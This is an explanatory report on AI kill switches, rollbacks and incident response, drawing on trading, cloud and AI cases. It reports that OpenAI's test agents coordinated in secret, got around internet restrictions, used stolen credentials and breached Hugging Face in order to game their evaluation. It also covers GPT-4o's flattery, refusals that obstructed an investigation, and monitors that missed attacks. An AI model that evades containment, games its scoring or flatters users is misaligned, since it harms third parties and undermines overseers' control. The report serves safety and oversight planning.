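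If a person gives the order, the software checks that they have the authority and records who they are. This step can take longer than planned. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), reports that the company's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed during two outages.

The flag then changes, and the new setting spreads to the machines. Most flags affect only new requests, so an answer the model is halfway through writing continues unless the operator cancels it separately. This hardly matters for a chatbot, which finishes in seconds, but an agent's job may run for hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers the computers on which OpenAI trains and tests models.

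Pan (2026), in *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, applies the harm-rate calculation to execution time alone. The result is the minimum harm an incident can do, however quickly people notice it and decide how to respond. Pan complains that teams measure a model's accuracy and spending but never this delay.

The operator still has to check that the feature is off, because a control panel that shows the flag as "off" proves only that the setting changed. A better test is to send requests as a customer would, through the website, the app and any direct connection, and check that the count of the model's outputs falls to zero.

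Users meanwhile get the fallback, which needs enough capacity to handle their requests. If a health assistant answers 3,000 questions an hour and a nurse can answer ten, replacing it would take 300 nurses. Its owner would probably have to settle for a fixed message and a telephone number for urgent cases.

To roll back a model, the operator redirects requests to an earlier version, ideally one already loaded on spare servers. The operator also has to restore the instructions, filters and tool settings that went with that version, or the company will be running a combination that nobody has tested.

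Companies that rent a model need a fallback even if their own product works perfectly. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises them to plan for a shutdown further up the supply chain, which the proposed shutdown laws would make more likely.

### How fast the order spreads

Machines commonly learn of a changed flag by checking for it at regular intervals. If their checks are evenly spread over an interval T, then

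share of machines updated after time t = t ÷ T (until every machine has checked)

Servers that check the kill switch setting every 60 seconds will all have stopped within a minute. If phone apps check only every 12 hours, about 8% of them will have the new setting after an hour, and half will have it after six hours.

The average machine waits half the interval T, so the harm done while the order spreads is the hourly rate multiplied by T ÷ 2. The image tool in the earlier example produced 200 abusive pictures an hour. After the order, it would produce fewer than two more with a switch on the servers, and about 1,200 more with a switch in the app. The real number for the app would be higher, because some phones are turned off and others run an old version that lacks the flag.

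The switch therefore belongs on the server. If the app has to send each request to the company's servers, the servers can refuse it regardless of the setting on the phone. A flag in the app is still useful for showing people a sensible message instead of an error.

Companies can also send a new setting to their machines instead of waiting for the machines to check for one. Cloudflare's system reaches 90% of its servers within seconds, which helps only if the setting is correct.

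### Where to cut

An operator can interrupt an AI system at several points between the user's screen and the power supply.

| Where the operator cuts | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Button in the product | New requests from that screen | Old versions of the app, direct connections to the model, scheduled jobs |
| Gateway, the server that passes requests to the model | New requests through that server | Answers in progress, requests by other routes |
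| Model | All output from that model | Programs that an agent has already started, other models |
| Tools, such as e-mail or payments | Actions of that kind | Conversations with users, actions through other tools |
| Credentials, the passwords and keys an agent uses | New access to the accounts they open | The model, and sessions that stay open until they expire |
| Whole service | Everything on the company's servers | Copies elsewhere, and consequences such as e-mails already sent |

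For the payment agent described earlier, cutting off the payment tool would stop the losses and still let the agent answer questions about bills. For the image tool, the gateway is a better place for the switch because the harm comes from the pictures themselves.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that each level allows narrow and broad cuts. An operator can block one internet address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The level may belong to somebody else, such as a cloud company, so the developer has to know whom to call. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive cut, or combination of cuts, that will end the incident.

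Some commercial products now combine several of these cuts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

### Why agents are harder to stop

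Once a chatbot stops writing, it does no further harm except through what people do with its earlier answers, but an agent can leave behind work that continues without it. If an agent starts three helpers and each of those starts three more, stopping the original leaves 12 others running, and the operator needs a list to find them all. OpenAI built Control Room to connect every research job that runs a model, so that staff can stop the jobs from one place.

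Agents also act through accounts on other companies' systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, reports a survey by the vendor NewCore in which most companies could not revoke an agent's access in one step. The obstacles were borrowed identities and missing owners. If an agent works under an employee's login, for instance, cutting off the agent also locks out the employee. When an agent has no owner, nobody knows which logins it has.

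An agent may hold credentials that its operator never gave it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents in that attack used credentials that third parties had left publicly exposed. OpenAI could stop its own models, but only those third parties could cancel the credentials.

A stop can also do damage when it comes between two steps. A customer is stranded if a travel agent program stops after cancelling their flight but before booking the replacement. If the payment agent sends money before recording the payment, a stop in between could make it pay the same bill twice when it restarts. Engineers can reduce this danger by giving every payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects a repeat, and by having the agent pause only at safe points. Even so, as Pan notes, staff have to repair half-processed queues by hand, and nobody can recall an e-mail that has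 already been sent.

Some limits work without anybody detecting a fault. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests four controls in code: an external stop combined with a cap on the number of steps, a ceiling on spending, a pause until a person approves the next action, and a breaker that trips when an agent repeats itself. If the payment agent had needed approval after every 100 payments, it would have stopped two and a half minutes into its run of errors. But that limit would be too burdensome for a company that pays thousands of bills a day, and a higher one would let more errors through.

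### Phones and downloaded weights

A model that runs entirely on a phone never has to contact the company, so the company can't shut it down by refusing requests at its servers. The developer can instead make the app renew its permission to run online periodically, and stop working without it. If each permission lasts a day, a shutdown reaches every unmodified copy within a day. However, travellers who have no connection when their permission expires also lose the feature.

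Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher quoted earlier, suggested to Hall a stricter version for data centres, in which chips stop unless an approved message arrives every minute. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar chip in 2024 that would need a valid licence to operate. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against people who try to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of the most advanced ones.

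None of this helps much once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete a permission check from the surrounding software, and today's chips do not need a licence to run.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

The evidence on how kill switches fail comes mostly from ordinary software, where companies have published detailed post-mortems. Each post-mortem describes a single failure, often as told by the company at fault, so together they cannot show how often switches work. They are still useful because AI services depend on the same kinds of feature flags, servers and rollbacks.

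Knight Capital, the trading firm mentioned earlier, is the most expensive case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the firm's loss at more than $460 million, somewhat above the figure that O'Brien and colleagues give. Knight settled without admitting or denying the Commission's findings.

In July 2012 Knight was adding a feature to the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The feature reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

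When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. The eventual loss was about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts.

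Knight also had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Engineers looked for the cause while the program kept sending orders. They then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse because the flag now turned on Power Peg there too. This is a warning for AI companies, because a rollback is supposed to be the less drastic response, but here the earlier version contained the fault. Disconnecting the program would have stopped the losses without anyone having to find the cause.

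### Google's red button

On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud disrupted many online services. *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a reprint of Google's official incident report by its customer Ventrata, describes how the failure happened. Two weeks before it, Google had added a feature to the program that checks whether each request is within a customer's quota. The feature had a "red button" to turn it off but no feature flag to turn it on gradually. Google released the software region by region, which would normally expose a fault early, but the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of change to a quota policy. On 12 June, such a change, which contained blank fields, spread around the world within seconds and made the program crash everywhere.

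Engineers began work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready at about 25 minutes, and its rollout finished within 40. Roughly 30 of the 40 minutes were therefore spent preparing and rolling out a switch that already existed. The largest regions took longer to recover, up to two hours and 40 minutes in one case, because so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database. Google's remedy is to make each copy wait a random, increasing time before it tries again. A company restoring a popular AI feature could cause a similar overload, and would do better to let users back in gradually.

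Google says that a feature flag would have exposed the fault during testing. Of several possible explanations for the missing flag, Congdon leans towards a lapse by a team or an individual, since flags were probably already standard practice for critical software. Congdon's conclusion that kill switches are "necessary but not sufficient" seems right. A flag would also have allowed the phased delivery that Microsoft recommends.

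### Cloudflare's untested combination

A kill switch triggered the fault behind Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers were rushing out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned it off with a kill switch.

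They had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule whose action was to "execute" another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of the program looked for the rule's result, found nothing and failed. The error had been in the code for years.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out |
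| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts; Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers start to reverse the change |
| 09:12 | Service returns |

The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The change took a minute to spread and another minute to undo. Google lost most of its time on execution, but 21 of Cloudflare's 25 minutes passed between the alert and the order to reverse the change, so a faster switch would have saved Cloudflare almost no time.

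Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". The switch did so much damage because it used a system that sends settings to every server at once. Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, which *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces to a change in database permissions. By 5 December, the company was already planning to introduce such settings in stages.

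Applying a kill switch in stages may cause little extra harm. If Cloudflare had applied the change to 1% of its servers and waited three minutes, which is how long its alerts took, the fault would have affected about 0.28% of traffic instead of 28%, assuming the servers carried equal loads. The same wait would let the image tool produce ten more pictures, but the payment agent would make 120 more wrong payments. The payment agent's owner should therefore rehearse the switch beforehand and then use it everywhere at once.

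### Stop controls in electronic trading

The SEC's market access rule, which predates Knight's loss, requires brokers to have controls that automatically block orders that exceed preset limits or look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must document the controls and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The limit matters because it acts before an order leaves the firm. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. An AI company with a live chart of user complaints but no automatic stop has much the same problem.

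AI agents that spend money, send messages or delete files could have similar limits, because software can count those actions as they happen. Harmful answers are harder to count because a person or program first has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

Knight's record also shows that a rule alone can achieve little. The rule had applied for over a year, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had checked that the existing controls worked as intended but had not asked what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. A smaller accident had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when test data leaked into live trading. The SEC found that the firm fixed that problem but did not look for others like it.

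### Choices in the design

Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects against a mistake or a malicious employee, but it delays the shutdown. If the second person needs ten minutes to wake up and log in, the payment agent makes another 400 wrong payments. One sensible option is to let one person stop a feature but require two to restart it, because a hasty restart brings the harm back.

A middle course between automatic and manual stops is to let people decide but require them to stop the system if they are unsure. OpenAI adopted this rule for its training runs and evaluations after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.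 With Control Room's 35 seconds to execute the stop, the worst case is about an hour, of which execution makes up 1%. According to Axios, OpenAI ultimately wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

An automatic stop won't trigger if the monitor misses the attack. Axios reports a test of the monitoring that Anthropic described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor missed 20 of 40 specially designed attacks in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time.

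A designer also has to decide whether the feature stays on or goes off when the switch breaks or the machines can't reach it. Google and Cloudflare both responded to their outages by moving towards staying on, so that a failed check no longer blocks customers. Hemingway recommends going off for AI agents, and Control Room stops models' output if it goes down itself. The two policies fit different risks. If a quota check fails and the feature stays on, a few customers may use more than they paid for, whereas an unsupervised agent may empty an account. But if the switch is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a feature that goes off with it is down for almost nine hours a year.

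Switches also trip by mistake. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change at Google wrongly disabled a feature flag. Google Cloud (2025) reports that this disrupted its rented computers for eight hours and 42 minutes, longer than either the Google or the Cloudflare outage described above.

An attacker who takes over the switch could cause an outage, or could quietly weaken the system, because the flags that control a chatbot can often turn off its safety filter too. Tight security helps prevent this, but it can also lock out the people who have to respond, as happened to Cloudflare's engineers. Cloudflare is now reviewing its "break glass" procedures, which give certain staff extra access in an emergency.

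The switch should also work when the rest of the system fails. During the November outage, some customers couldn't log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare tool that was down. Google's own outage took down its status page, so it couldn't post its first public notice for about an hour.

A kill switch and its monitoring need upkeep. Ten flags that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, so a team cannot test them all. It can delete flags it no longer needs, avoid reusing old ones, and test the switch on each type of feature it might have to stop. Monitoring also takes ongoing computing power. SecurityWeek reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

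### Can a switch contain an AI incident?

Some critics think this effort is misdirected. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) says in its summary that the kill switch is dead but containment is not. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that talk of a single kill switch is "reductive" because AI involves a web of connected technologies. Axios points out that powerful systems run on many computers, with no single plug to pull, and that researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

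The criticism is right about a single button, and also that a kill switch acts late. An agent that has broken into another company's computers has already done harm by the time somebody turns it off. Tighter limits on what it could reach might have prevented the break-in.

But most AI products run on servers that their owner controls or rents, where an operator can cut off requests, tools or power. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall that a global shutdown would be almost impossible but that local cuts could be enough for the incidents seen so far. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. This is the company's judgement in hindsight, but if it is correct, the team would have had ample time to use even a slow switch.

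Access permissions limit how much harm an agent can do in an hour, and a kill switch limits how many hours it has, so their effects multiply. If the owner of the payment agent halved both the number of payments it could make each minute and the response time, the number of wrong payments would fall by three-quarters, from 1,200 to 300.

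## Cases in which AI features were switched off or rolled back

Technology companies have been withdrawing AI products in a hurry for about a decade. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, after 16 hours because users had got it to post racist abuse. In 2022 Meta took down its public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it produced convincing falsehoods.

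Six later cases are documented well enough to compare stage by stage. In the table, "first warning" means the earliest warning now publicly known, whether or not the company acted on it.

| Case | Start of harm | First warning | Decision | Action taken | Harm in the meantime | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini's pictures of people | Early February 2024 | Users' complaints, by 21 February | 22 February | Paused all pictures of people | False historical pictures; no count | From late August 2024, for paying users first |
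| OpenAI: GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | 27–28 April | Changed the model's instructions, then rolled it back | Support for delusions and harmful ideas; no count | Earlier version back around 29 April |
| xAI: Grok's image editing | 29 December 2025 | Public complaints within days | 9 and 14 January 2026 | Limited the tool to paying users, then blocked some edits | About 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images in 11 days | Other image editing continued |
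| Meta: pictures based on Instagram accounts | 7 July 2026 | Criticism within three days | By 10 July | Removed that one function | No count | None announced |
| Google: invented satellite images in Google Earth | 30 July 2026 | The same evening | 31 July | Withdrew the feature | Fake images of disasters; no count | Promised after stronger safeguards, with no date |
| OpenAI: agents that attacked Hugging Face | 11 July 2026, when the breach began | Late May | 19–20 July | Stopped the tests, then shut down the models | Intrusion into another company's systems | Some research resumed under new controls by late August |

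In all six cases, the companies appear to have lost more time before release, in noticing the problem, or in deciding what to do about it than in switching the feature off or rolling it back.

### Features withdrawn soon after launch

In early February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were circulating pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Google paused all pictures of people the day after it publicly acknowledged the problem, and began restoring the feature about six months later. Waiting for the repair before acting would have left the fault in place for those six months.

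Google acted even faster with Google Earth. On 30 July 2026 it added a tool that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. That evening Henk van Ess, a researcher who checks online claims using public sources, warned that people could easily misuse it, according to 404 Media's *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images*. Google withdrew the tool the next day. It said that professionals had found the tool useful but that some of the images people were sharing appeared to break its rules.

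Most of the avoidable delay in this case came before the launch. Van Ess said in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) that he had asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bombed hospital in Gaza, and that it had refused none of them. A filter that blocked even half of such requests would let all four through only one time in 16. A tester could have made the same four requests in a few minutes before release. NPR, Brumfiel's outlet, also easily made images of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on an Iranian island with a strategic oil terminal.

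After withdrawing the feature, Google could not recall images that people had already saved. It had put a hidden watermark in each one so that its other tools could identify it as AI-generated, but the watermark helps only people who think to check. Investigators, whom others rely on to catch fakes, use satellite images to verify reports from places they can't reach, so a convincing fake can mislead them.

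In a narrower rollback, Meta withdrew one function of a new image generator and kept the rest in service. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) announced the generator at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The function let people create pictures based on any public Instagram account by typing the account's name. It drew widespread criticism over privacy, including from a Hollywood union, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. At 3:45 p.m. on 10 July, 76 hours and 40 minutes after the announcement, Meta said the function was no longer available.

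Meta said it had meant to let people control whether others could use their public content. But someone who had never heard of the feature would not know to refuse, or to complain if a stranger made a picture of them. Complaints are therefore a weak way to detect problems here, because the people at risk are not the people using the tool.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users excessively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported destructive ideas. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so even a rare type of bad answer could have reached many of them.

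OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the rollback but gave little detail. A few days later the company published a longer account, which Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

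The testers were right, and the measurements misled OpenAI. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures whether they like a model's answers can count flattery as an improvement. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this might have weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) concludes that companies should test a model's personality as they would any other safety risk.

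After the release, OpenAI watched the reaction for two days. Chief executive Sam Altman confirmed over the weekend that the company knew of the problem, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began the rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

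Carrying out the rollback therefore took roughly a quarter of the time between the full release and the end of the rollback. Changing the instructions was a sensible stopgap, and a team could prepare such a change in advance for any model it may have to roll back.

### Grok and the cost of partial measures

On 29 December 2025 the social network X added a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to undress women and children in the pictures or put them in sexual poses.

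The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million images showed women in a sexualised way.

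Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the two figures. An estimate of 65% from 20,000 images has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images in the full total. The counts differ mainly because the newspaper counted only images of women and used a cautious method. The nonprofit's figure averages about 11,400 images an hour, well above the peak of 6,700 that Gomez and colleagues give. People measuring this harm don't agree on what to count.

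X needed no special monitoring to learn of the problem, because Grok was posting many of the images publicly on X itself. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. X spent the response time deciding what to do, and then introducing measures that did not fully work.

On 9 January Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images (Nolan, 2026). This let fewer people use the tool but did not forbid the abuse. Five days later, according to DW, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also blocked some requests by country.

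Even then, the abuse continued by other routes. TechSpot (2026) reports that in tests by The Verge, reporters in Britain could still use free accounts to undress pictures of real women through X's apps and website. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app also still did this. X could have found these gaps by testing every route before the announcement.

By a rough calculation from the nonprofit's average rate, turning image editing off completely after three days instead of restricting it after 11 would have prevented about 2.2 million sexualised images. If the first restriction cut the rate by 90%, Grok would still have made about 137,000 more in the five days before the second restriction. Nobody has published the real reduction, so the 137,000 figure only illustrates how much harm can continue after a mostly effective restriction.

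Blocking only the worst requests is also difficult. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on X, found that the abuse recurred over time and often worked through a series of small edits. A request that looks harmless can be harmful when applied to a particular photograph, so a filter that searches for nudity or explicit words would miss much of this abuse. Turning off all editing of photographs of real people would be a blunter measure, but a company could do this in the first hour and decide later which edits to allow again.

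### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The most serious case involved models under test rather than a product. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can find and exploit software weaknesses, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model that it did not intend to release. The agents were meant to work separately, with restricted internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt for the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored answers so that they could fool it.

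OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the breach:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to the evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping it was not necessary.
- On 4 July heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The next day responders found signs that somebody had taken control of it, and they took it offline.
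- On 7 July OpenAI resumed the evaluations, and by the following day the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

Hugging Face was breached between 11 and 13 July. The advice on 27 June looks like the most damaging mistake, because stopping an evaluation would not have harmed any customers. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

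The restart was a different kind of error. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same tendency to look for ways round them. The leaders who handled the July outage also did not know that the message board was significant, although colleagues had seen it in use about six weeks earlier. A written rule requiring someone to explain the cause before a restart might have brought the two teams together.

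OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour but was not running them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI began its response on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its network. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had stolen the same credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company did not know of the breach for a week.

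OpenAI's shutdown came too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already ended the attack on its systems two days after detecting it, according to a Tom's Hardware report citing the Wall Street Journal. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. The shutdown interrupted a separate attack on OpenAI's own research systems, where agents had gained administrator access on the day of the alert.

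The shutdown started quickly but was slow to finish. OpenAI stopped the active evaluations shortly after it began investigating the alert, and on 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running at all. It reported shutting down all work that used the unreleased family of models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more copy, which had been getting little traffic. A faster kill switch would not have stopped that copy any sooner, because nobody had listed it for shutdown.

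Hugging Face also had delays. The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they had not always done so. The attackers ran code on dozens of the company's servers, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

### California's lawsuit

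On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office argues the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. It relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than the reporting rules in SB 53.

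OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the company also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. The company's own timeline supports the claim that it missed warnings, but it is harder to say whether it should have foreseen an attack on another company. In May and June its staff had seen agents break the rules of a test, which is less serious than a multi-day intrusion by hundreds of agents.

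The state wants a court order to stop OpenAI's alleged practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court may count differently, and the state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations, but the order would probably matter more than a fine to a company of this size.

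### What withdrawal costs users

The best evidence of how withdrawing an AI feature hurts users comes from companion chatbots. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, stopped the companions from taking part in erotic role-play. The app kept working, and each companion kept its name and appearance. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same one, and these users were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before the change.

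Part of that evidence comes from posts in an online forum, where the most upset users are probably the most likely to write. It shows that withdrawal can cause grief, but not what share of users felt it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and brought it back for paying users within days because so many people objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the 2025 protests. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model without warning made both groups angrier.

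OpenAI said before retiring GPT-4o that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but at ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands of people. They valued the model largely for its warmth, the same quality OpenAI had rolled back in April 2025 when it became excessive. A company therefore can't assume that the people most exposed to a harmful feature will welcome its removal. Some of them may depend on it, and a sudden change could hurt them most.

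A company has no time to give users two weeks' notice in an emergency, but it can still write the message in advance, explain what has changed and why, keep past conversations available, and tell distressed users where to find help. It should also expect many upset messages, which could delay the staff handling the original incident.

Users can lose the use of an AI tool during an incident even when its maker hasn't withdrawn it. While Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, it tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. It now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

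Removing only the harmful function does less damage to legitimate users. When Meta removed one function from its image generator, people could still use the tool to restore old family photographs. When Google withdrew its whole Google Earth tool, professionals who were using it well lost it too. But removing a single function is only safe if it stops the harm. Meta's function was easy to separate from the rest, while X tried to separate harmful edits from harmless ones and left gaps.

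### Incidents that never become public

Public cases are a biased sample, because an incident that a company contains in ten minutes rarely makes the news. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to investigators, or about a third at most.

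The bias can badly distort estimates of response times. A company might contain 90 of its 100 incidents within an hour and the other ten only after three days. If all the slow ones but only one in ten of the quick ones became public, outsiders would know of 19 incidents, and more than half of those would have lasted three days, compared with a true share of 10%. Harm that nobody ever notices has the opposite effect. Databases of AI incidents cover more cases but depend on much the same publicity.

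The published times are also less exact than they look. Meta's notice shows when the company updated its announcement, but the function may have stopped working earlier. News reports don't resolve this, because some conflict with the companies' own accounts. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) says Meta's function lasted a week, twice as long as Meta's own dates allow. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) calls Google's withdrawal quiet, although the company had announced it on X. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose models were responsible, but OpenAI dates that message to 20 July, nine days after the breach began.

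Companies write most of the timelines themselves and choose where to start them. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is more useful than Meta's short statement because it begins before release and includes an unwelcome warning.

Independent investigation helps but has so far covered only part of the response. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand full transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say this left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not examine how the company investigated the attack or planned to prevent another. Unless the California case brings out the underlying records, readers must therefore rely on OpenAI's own account of when its staff declined to stop the evaluation, restarted it and finally shut it down.

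## Blocking users who misuse a system

Withdrawing a feature takes it away from everyone, which makes sense when the feature itself is the problem. When a system serves most people well but a few use it to do harm, the company that runs it can block those few and keep it available to everyone else. This works only if the company identifies the right people and can keep them out.

### From suspicion to a ban

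OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Automated systems scan what people write and how they behave, and flag anything that may break the rules. Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the person's earlier use. They can dismiss the case, send it for closer review or find a violation. If the violation deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The person can appeal.

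Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using reports from users as well as automated detection.

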